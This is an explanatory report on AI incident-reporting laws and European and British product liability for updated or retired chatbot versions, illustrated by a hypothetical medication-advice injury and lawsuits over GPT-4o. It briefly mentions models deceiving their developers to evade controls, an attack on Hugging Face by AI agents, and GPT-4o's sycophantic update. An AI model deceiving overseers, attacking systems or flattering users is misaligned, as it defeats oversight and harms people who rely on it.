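The European Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025 but was still consulting on a draft that autumn. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) mainly criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one event. Its examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed up prices by reacting to each other. Successive versions of a system raise a similar problem. If three versions each give the same bad advice to a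 few people, a regulator might receive several separate reports and miss the pattern. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk, but a separate part of the AI Act may cover the model behind it. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it since 2 August 2026.

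A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first to sign, turns "undue delay" into fixed deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health after learning that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report must identify the model and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. It should also mention related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as near misses.

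If the woman lives in the EU and the developer has signed the code, her hospital stay could therefore be reportable even though the chatbot isn't high-risk. The 15 days would probably start in June, when her complaint linked the bleeding to the chatbot. The developer would then have to analyse inputs and outputs that she deleted in February. It could send the AI Office the results of reruns on the archived weights, but not her conversation.

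The code requires developers to name the model, but the name may not identify the version. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's life cycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including any further training by the same developer. If the January and April versions came from the same pre-trained network, they could legally count as one model. This would make it harder for a developer to argue that its duties ended when it replaced the January version, but the report might not show which version gave the advice.

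The rules may also miss some incidents that people would expect them to cover. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the act, but that future incidents may not be.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of *frontier models* (general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations) to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception even if no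 one has been hurt, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

The woman's injury would not qualify under SB 53. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and a catastrophic risk under the law has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. If a chatbot gave thousands of people slightly dangerous medical advice, the law would apply only if the injuries could be traced to a single incident on that scale.

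New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The final version adopts California's definition of an incident, whereas an earlier version covered incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The act gives developers much less time to report than California does, so a company that operates in both states will probably prepare its reports to meet New York's deadline.

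A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to identify the model version. The duty to report covers incidents involving any of the developer's frontier models and begins when the developer discovers the incident, so it should still apply after a version is retired. The public can use the same reporting channel, but the California Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers.

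California exempts these reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. From it, another developer might learn that two companies had been deceived by their own models, but probably not how to check its own model for the same behaviour.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended *adverse event reporting* to monitor the effects of AI after release. They argued that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems it uncovered, perhaps without new powers over AI. For example, a report about medical advice could go to a health regulator. California chose a narrower system in SB 53, which makes reporting mandatory only for much rarer events.

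| | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| **Deadline** | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches of EU law; 10 for a death; otherwise 15 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; otherwise 15 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
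| **First reader** | National authority or AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Version** | Article silent; template asks for software version | Model involved | Not required | Not required |
| **Retired versions** | Not mentioned; duty probably continues | Probably covered as part of the same model | Not mentioned; duty probably continues | Not mentioned; duty probably continues |
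| **What other developers receive** | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | Annual anonymised summary | Annual report |

### The Medicare portal case

All of these deadlines depend on when a company learns about an incident, so they do not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. One incident, in June 2026, involved access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the Australian government in September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

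EU and Californian deadlines do not apply to notices to the Australian government, but they show how the timing would look under a 15-day rule. The 15 days would run from discovery, so the weeks between June and August would not count. A company that discovered such an incident on 25 August and gave notice on 5 September would meet the deadline, but if it had discovered the incident on 1 August and waited until September, it would be more than two weeks late.

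The first delay can do more damage than the second, because the portal's access logs may be gone before anyone looks for them. Legislators can still ask the developer why it took so long, and a hearing gives them a forum in Bovens's sense. But without the logs, they will have to rely more on the company's account.

A rule could shorten the delay between a failure and its discovery by requiring a minimum standard of monitoring, as Article 72 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. A stricter reporting deadline alone could lengthen it by giving companies a reason to monitor less carefully, since they would then discover fewer incidents that they have to report.

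### Public incident databases

People who have no legal duty to report a failure can still report it. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that accepts submissions about alleged harms and near harms involving AI. The woman or her doctor could submit her case. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds cases by searching the news instead. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to be compatible with the OECD's work, which could make it easier to compare incidents between countries.

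Anyone can read these databases, including other developers, who can't see confidential reports to regulators. But the databases depend heavily on journalists, who are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than a common one. A news story may also name only the product, so a developer can't tell which version failed or what the user asked.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) add in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that many entries describe how people used AI rather than how a system behaved. In one, New Orleans police used banned facial recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use it, so an engineer could learn little from the entry about faults in the software. Counting such entries shows how often different kinds of AI story reach the news, but it is a poor measure of how often a particular model fails.

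### What 480 public incidents show

The AI Incident Database is the best public source for checking whether companies discover and report their own failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) narrowed 1,365 records from the database to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. It then checked the records for signs of nine practices required or recommended by the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

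Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 95% of the incidents. There was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of incidents, or of a formal report in 82.9% of the cases serious enough to require one under Article 73. Companies were better at reacting once a failure was public. In 57.5% of cases someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm had occurred.

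The 77.1% figure measures what the public can see and does not show that companies broke the law. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to search news reports and other records for keywords, and did not check the results against the judgement of legal experts. A company might monitor its system carefully without any journalist mentioning it. The paper sometimes calls missing evidence "non-compliance", but most of the incidents happened before Articles 72 and 73 could have applied to anyone, and many of the systems may never have been subject to EU law.

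The 95% figure has a similar problem, since failures that companies find and correct quietly rarely reach a public database. Suppose companies and outsiders each discover half of all failures, and 5% of the failures companies discover become public, compared with 95% of those outsiders discover. Outsiders will then account for 95% of the public cases. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the share found by outsiders depends greatly on whose records a researcher uses.

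Mumtaz and colleagues attach most importance to the 24 incidents that companies discovered through their own monitoring. Of these, 21 (87.5%) showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with about 24 (5.3%) of the other 456. They acknowledge that the first percentage is based on very few incidents and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the software used the way an incident was discovered as one of its signs of compliance with Article 72. Incidents found by internal monitoring were therefore bound to score better. The study did not measure whether these companies repaired their systems faster or had fewer repeat failures in later versions, which would be more convincing evidence.

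### Reports from individual users

A single complaint about a chatbot may be a misunderstanding or a rare accident. Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people who use or are affected by a particular system report bad experiences to an organisation that looks for patterns. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an independent body, and it would decide in advance which patterns should lead to action.

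Dai and colleagues base their proposed reporting system for AI on VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. Anyone can submit a report to VAERS, and officials investigate if a problem appears more often than expected. This can reveal a link between a vaccine and a rare heart condition that no individual doctor would have noticed. As an AI example, they describe a hospital where staff report errors by a program that takes notes during appointments. Together, the reports might show that the program often makes mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule.

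In the medication case, suppose an independent body normally receives two reports a month about a chatbot's advice on blood thinners, then receives nine in the month after a new release. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, nine or more would occur by chance in about one month in 4,200. The increase would justify an investigation, but it would not prove that the new version was worse, because a newspaper article about chatbots and blood thinners could also have prompted more people to report.

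Something similar happened without a formal reporting system after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Dai and colleagues note that so many users posted about the same problem that OpenAI noticed. But a fault that affects a small group of patients may never attract enough attention on social media, and the patients have no way of finding each other.

Frequent releases make it harder to collect enough reports of a fault to trigger an investigation. Suppose the independent body investigates after 20 reports of the same fault, and each version receives three a month for the six months it is in service. If the count restarts with every release, it reaches only 18 and the body never investigates. If the count continues across versions, it reaches 20 in the seventh month, but the newest version may no longer have the fault. The body could therefore record the version in every report and check both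 totals. Users can't always see which version answered them, so the developer would have to attach it automatically.

Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Developers have a mixed incentive to create one, because they would learn about faults earlier but would also leave a dated record of what they knew. An independent body would be more trustworthy as its operator, but it would need access to version histories and perhaps conversations, which companies and users may have reasons to withhold.

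### What aviation has that AI lacks

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

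The United States responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Dai and colleagues cite as another model for AI. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, pays for the system, but NASA, the space agency, has run it since 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, so they have less reason to fear telling it the truth.

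NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except when they involve accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to those who can correct them, and publishes a newsletter and a searchable database for everyone else.

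Parts of this system exist for AI, but no country has combined them. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they report serious dangers, but it doesn't protect a developer from penalties if the developer's own report reveals that it broke the law. In the EU, the AI Office receives reports under the code of practice and also investigates the companies that send them. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report as little as the law allows.

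Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for reporting near misses with AI. This is a serious gap, because near misses are far more common than disasters and people can often discuss them more openly. The TWA passengers might have lived if their pilots had heard about another airline's near miss. If a pharmacist catches a dangerous answer from a chatbot, no equivalent organisation exists to remove the names and warn every developer.

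Some of aviation's advantages would be hard to reproduce for AI. Pilots are trained professionals who usually recognise a near miss, whereas the woman in the medication case thought the chatbot's answer was helpful. An aircraft model may also stay in service for decades, so a report about it remains useful for a long time. A developer may replace a chatbot version twice before anyone has analysed a report about it.

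In one respect, however, AI developers could act on reports faster than airlines. An airline has to retrain its pilots to avoid repeating another airline's mistake. If an independent body circulated an anonymised question about blood thinners and anti-inflammatories, every developer could test its current model on it a few hundred times that afternoon and keep the question for testing the next model.

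## How European product liability law treats updates and replaced versions

A report to a regulator may protect other patients, but it won't pay the hospital bill of the woman in the medication case. If she lives in the EU, she may have a claim under *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she wouldn't need to find out who had trained the model badly or approved its release.

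The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives two reasons for such a rule, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). Manufacturers can spread the cost of accidents over all their customers through prices or insurance, and injured people have great difficulty getting evidence. Both reasons apply to a chatbot that has millions of users and runs on a network even its makers can't fully explain.

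### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the buyer's device or the user accesses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A free chatbot is also covered if the company supplies it as part of its business.

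Information, however, is not a product. The directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction) exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

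The developer could argue that the woman is in the same position as that reader. She could reply that the software composed the advice in answer to her question, and the recitals mention damage that software causes "through its execution". Her argument seems stronger, since covering AI was among the reasons for the reform, but the text doesn't settle the point. If she loses on this point, the directive's other rules can't help her.

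### If the January version came out before 9 December 2026

The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules covered those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the text to "after 8 December 2026", though many summaries still give the uncorrected date. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that the law that applies depends on when the product reached the market, not simply on when someone brings a claim.

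If the developer had released the January version on 1 October 2026, the old rules would govern the woman's claim, even though she asked her question and went to hospital in 2027. The developer could dispute that software was a product, because the old rules left this uncertain. She would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, without the new directive's evidence rules, which would have helped her. She could also sue for negligence or breach of contract under national law, but for negligence she would have to show that the company was at fault.

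An update after 9 December might bring the chatbot under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that any "substantial modification or update" may do this to an older product. That seems too broad, because the directive treats a product as new only after a *substantial* modification. If the developer changed the system prompt on 20 December to make answers shorter, the chatbot would probably stay under the old law.

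### If it came out afterwards

Now suppose the developer released the January version on 15 December 2026. The new directive applies if that version is a separate product. But the developer could argue that the product is the chatbot service, which it launched years earlier, and that the December release only updated it. The directive defines "placing on the market" as the first time a product becomes available in the EU. It doesn't specify whether each version of a model is a separate product.

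If the December release was an update, the woman could still argue that it was a substantial modification. A court would look first at product safety law, such as the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, for a threshold. If there isn't one, Article 4 of the directive sets two conditions, and a change must meet both:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
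- It makes the product riskier, adds a new danger or alters the kind of danger that the product poses.

The recitals describe a looser test, in which a change to the product's risk profile would be enough by itself, but only the articles are binding.

New weights usually change how a chatbot performs. A developer that replaces its models every few months could try to avoid the first condition by mentioning future replacements in its original risk assessment. A court might well hold that expecting some new version is different from foreseeing what a particular version would do. The second condition could exclude a release that was safer in every respect, but such releases are probably uncommon. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm.

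A system can also undergo a substantial modification through continued learning, in which case the directive treats the modified product as newly available from the moment the change occurs. This matters more for systems that keep training on new data while in service than for ordinary chatbots.

### What the April replacement changes

The same uncertainty applies to the April 2027 version, which replaced the January one. The table shows what would follow for people the April version harms.

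| The April version is | Law that applies to later patients | Ten-year limit on their claims |
|---|---|---|
| **An ordinary update** | The law that already covered the product | Runs from the original release |
| **A substantial modification** | The new directive | Restarts in April 2027 |
| **A new product** | The new directive | Starts in April 2027 |

The classification makes little difference to the woman. The January version caused her injury, and replacing that version does not release the developer from liability. If she first learned of the damage, the defect and the company's identity in June 2027, she has three years from then to sue. She must also sue within ten years of the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. Restarting the ten-year period in April wouldn't give her more time, because the new period applies to damage from the modified product.

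The difference could be large for later patients. If the chatbot came out before December 2026 and every later version counts as an ordinary update, the old law might still govern an injury in 2030. Developers would therefore often have reason to call a release an update, though this would be awkward if they had advertised it as a new model with its own name and system card.

The ten-year limit could even end a person's right to compensation before they are injured. Suppose a company launches a chatbot on 1 March 2027 and updates it for ten years without a substantial modification. If a version released in 2036 injures someone on 1 April 2037, that right would have expired a month earlier. A court would have good reason to avoid this result by treating one of the releases as a new product. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asks whether repeatedly updated software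 causes difficulties with the equivalent British limit.

### Defects that appear after release

A car maker usually loses control of a car when it sells it, but an AI developer can keep changing its chatbot. The directive therefore treats a product as within the *manufacturer's control* for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A court judging whether a product was safe enough must consider both what users were entitled to expect and the date the product left the manufacturer's control. For a chatbot on the developer's own servers, that date is probably the day the developer retires it.

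The period of control also affects two defences in Article 11. The *later-defect defence* lets a company avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. The *development-risk defence* requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Article 11(2) removes only the later-defect defence, and does so when the defect results from software, an update, a lack of updates needed to maintain safety, or a substantial modification, provided that these were within the manufacturer's control. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes this change the same way.

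Under the old rules, OpenAI could have defended its April 2025 update to GPT-4o by arguing that the model was not sycophantic when it first came out. A developer that released a similar update to a product covered by the new directive could not rely on that argument.

Missing updates matter because a model can become unsafe while its weights stay the same. For example, a chatbot might correctly describe two drugs as safe together when it is released in December, but in February a medicines regulator discovers a dangerous interaction. If the developer does nothing and a patient follows the old advice in March, the developer could not avoid liability by pointing out that the advice was right in December. However, the directive's recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity and add that the directive creates no duty to supply them. A developer might therefore argue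 for a narrower reading, although Article 11(2) refers to safety in general.

The development-risk defence remains, but it would be hard to use against the woman. Doctors have long known that anti-inflammatories increase the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners. The defect was the model's tendency to deny this, which a tester could have found by asking the question enough times. Under the recitals, courts should consider the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

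The defence is more likely to succeed for a fault that appears only with a rare combination of prompt, saved notes and tool results. The developer would have to persuade the court that no known method, however expensive, could have found it. Member states can restrict the defence for particular products if they have good public-interest reasons. Hungary has limited it for pharmaceuticals, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

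### A better successor as evidence

If the April version answers the woman's question correctly, she may want to cite this as evidence that the January version was defective. Under Article 7(3), a court can't find a product defective solely because a better one, including an update, was already available or came out later. Without this rule, every improvement would count as an admission that the previous version was defective, and a developer might delay a correction for fear of lawsuits.

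A better later version can't be the "sole reason" for finding a defect, but the woman could combine the April version's answer with test results showing that the January version often got the question wrong. The court must also take into account any recall or other safety intervention by the company or an authority. She would therefore have more useful evidence if the developer had withdrawn the January version because of its medical advice than if it had replaced that version on schedule, though even a recall doesn't create a presumption of defect.

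Another patient's lawsuit could also help her. The recitals of the European Union's product liability directive allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule is meant for products such as pacemakers, where a fault in one unit suggests that others may share it. It seems to suit running copies of the same weights even better, because they are identical. It would be much harder to apply to the April version, because training might have removed the fault.

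### Evidence from the developer

The woman deleted her conversation in February, and the developer holds nearly all the other evidence. Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the developer to disclose it. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps her hospital records, proof that she had an account, and her own statement. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

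The company may also have to create documents by compiling information it already has. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, the German draft allowed courts to order the disclosure of testing materials and product monitoring data. A court could therefore order a summary of all complaints about blood thinners. It's less clear whether a court could make the developer run her question through the archived weights, since this would create new evidence rather than compile existing information.

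If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive contains no general duty to preserve conversations or old weights. A company that had routinely deleted her conversation in March, before she complained, would probably not trigger the presumption. A breach of mandatory safety rules also leads to a presumption of defect, which would apply if the law required the product to keep logs and it could not. But the AI Act's logging duties don't cover an ordinary chatbot.

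Article 10 also helps a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity. She needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is *likely*, and doesn't have to explain how the network works. If she establishes a defect, and such defects typically cause injuries like hers, the court must presume that the defect caused her injury. The developer can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

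Suppose the developer has rerun her question and discloses that the January version gave dangerous advice in 30% of answers. That is strong evidence of a defect, but on this figure alone she probably received a correct answer. Her behaviour afterwards is also evidence. If 80% of people who get the dangerous advice go on to take both drugs, compared with 5% of those who get a warning, the probability that she received the dangerous advice is

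0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 87%.

These percentages are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that she asked the question. It shows how a claim might succeed without a transcript, as long as the old weights or good test records survive.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Eversheds Sutherland's 3 November survey listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The survey did not list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). On 4 December Matheson reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible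 department expected to meet the deadline.

A delay can hurt claimants. National courts must interpret existing law in line with an overdue directive as far as they can, but a patient generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. The woman's position might therefore depend on where she lives.

National laws also differ in detail, although the directive leaves countries little freedom. German courts can order third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence. If a pharmacy ran the chatbot and the woman sued only the pharmacy, the court could order the model's developer to hand over relevant evidence, though the developer could refuse to reveal its trade secrets. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulties, as Eversheds Sutherland notes, which makes the presumptions easier to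 obtain.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims under national law that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People whose losses fall outside product liability, such as job applicants unfairly rejected by an AI system, therefore have to rely on national rules of evidence or on other laws, including those against discrimination.

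### The British proposal

The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old European rules. Northern Ireland has to implement the directive under its post-Brexit arrangements. The Law Commission is consulting on reforms to the British act from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. It expects to publish a final report in late 2027, according to its project page, *Product liability*. The government would then decide whether to change the law.

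The proposals would treat software and AI systems as products and restart the ten-year limit after a substantial modification by the producer. According to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), defendants could no longer argue that a defect arose after release if they had made or authorised certain changes or failed to supply updates. The development-risk defence would remain available.

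The most original proposal applies when a defect is exceptionally difficult to prove. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains that the company could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. Suppose the woman's damages are £20,000 and the only dispute is about the defect. Accepting it would cost the company about £10,000. If the company thinks it has a 70% chance of losing, contesting it would cost £14,000 on average, plus legal fees. Accepting the defect would save the company money, but the woman would receive half of what she had lost, and the public might never learn what went wrong with the model.

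The Law Commission would also add seven principles for judging defects, and a product that failed any one of them would be defective. A product would fail one of these principles if it was materially more dangerous than others available at the time that offered at least the same benefits. A rival chatbot that gave correct advice in January might therefore be enough to prove the woman's case, whereas under the EU directive a better product can't be the sole reason for finding a defect. The April version would not count because it did not exist yet. Mondaq objects that these alternative principles could undermine the existing test, which considers all the circumstances together.

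### Manufacturers' objections

Freshfields, a law firm that advises businesses, argues that the EU could have covered software without going nearly so far, and that it "fundamentally rebalanced" the system in favour of claimants and their lawyers. Jones Day argues more specifically that claimants officially have to prove their case, but the presumptions might significantly weaken this requirement in practice. Companies also fear *fishing expeditions*, in which claimants demand large numbers of documents in the hope of finding something useful. Germany's upper house proposed an explicit ban on these, but the final act doesn't contain one.

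The criticism about scope is fair. The disclosure rules and presumptions apply to a lawnmower as well as to a chatbot, and a careful developer may have to pay for an accident that wasn't its fault. But without these rules, an injured person would often have a right to compensation and no realistic way to prove the claim. The developer can test the January weights thousands of times, while the woman has no access to them. If the company has kept good records, it can also rebut a presumption much more easily than she could prove a defect without help.

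The effect on safety is harder to predict. A developer that has to pay for bad medical advice has a reason to test for it, but one that fears disclosure might also write down less about known faults. Other companies can learn from some lawsuits, because the directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts in product liability cases and the Commission to collect them in a public database. This won't cover cases that settle, since they produce no judgment.

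### Who can claim, and from whom

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the European Union's directive. They can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes. Nobody can claim for financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. The woman could claim her hospital costs and lost wages, while compensation for pain would depend on national law. If the chatbot had given her bad investment advice instead, she would have no claim under the directive.

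The developer can't avoid liability through its terms of use, and a warning that "chatbots can make mistakes" would not make a defective chatbot safe. However, a court could reduce her compensation if she was also at fault, for example by ignoring her doctor's clear instruction never to take anti-inflammatories.

If a pharmacy had offered the chatbot under its own name, the injured person could sue the pharmacy as the manufacturer and the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. Each could be liable for the whole amount. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the pharmacy's design or instructions, such as an instruction in the system prompt to leave out warnings. A pharmacy would also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified a model outside the developer's control and then offered it to customers. Free and open-source software is exempt when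 supplied outside a commercial activity, but a pharmacy that built it into a commercial chatbot could still be liable.

When the developer is outside the EU, the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU can also be liable. If every company an injured person could sue is insolvent or no longer exists, the directive permits member states to compensate that person through a special scheme but does not require them to have one.

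## Lawsuits over retired models and closed companies

Canada and the United States have no equivalent of the EU's new directive, so injured users there rely on older law about careless statements, unsafe products and unfair business practices. In one of the first chatbot cases to test that law, a dispute over an air fare, the airline came close to arguing that a chatbot should be held responsible for its own actions.

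### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduction, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

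Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

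Rivers decided the rest of the case under ordinary negligence law. The airline owed its customer reasonable care, the chatbot's answer was misleading, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

Moffatt did not need to know which version of the chatbot had answered him, and Air Canada gave him no information about how it worked. In February 2023 an employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and told him the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update would not have affected his claim because he had kept a screenshot of the old answer, whereas the woman in the medication case has no copy of the answer she received.

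Other courts don't have to follow a small claims tribunal's decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. The case also involved only the deployer, so it doesn't settle what a company that supplies a chatbot to an airline might owe.

### The claims over GPT-4o

Some lawsuits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim that the product's design was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users.

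The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent on it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm. In October 2025 they added a claim that the company had weakened its rules on self-harm two months before Adam's death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports. Other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement. No court has yet found any of these allegations to be true.

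OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death, argued he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI has publicly admitted that an update in late April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic, but Adam died on 11 April, two weeks earlier. His parents therefore can't rely on the admission alone and have to show that an earlier version of GPT-4o was also defective.

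Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott's lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to the medication case. Their son Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs but began answering them after the release of GPT-4o. They say that on 31 May 2025 it suggested he take a sedative on top of a herbal drug and did not warn him that the combination could kill him. OpenAI responded that his conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

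OpenAI made this statement to a newspaper and might not rely on it in court. The model's retirement would be a weak defence to a claim for compensation, which concerns the product Nelson used. Retirement matters more when plaintiffs ask a court to order a change, since there is little point in ordering OpenAI to correct a model it has withdrawn. Nelson's parents have instead asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health, a newer service that connects the chatbot to users' medical records.

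Until 14 January 2027, an expert witness could still test two dated releases of GPT-4o in OpenAI's API. These may differ from the version Nelson used in ChatGPT, and the tests would lack his saved memories and the system prompt. After that date, an expert would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to run the old weights.

AI companies also change their names and legal forms. The Raines sued OpenAI, Inc. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC. By the time Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over her daughter Alice's death, those companies had become OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and her complaint, *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), gives both the old and new names. A company normally keeps its debts when it changes its name or legal form, so the Raines did not lose their defendants.

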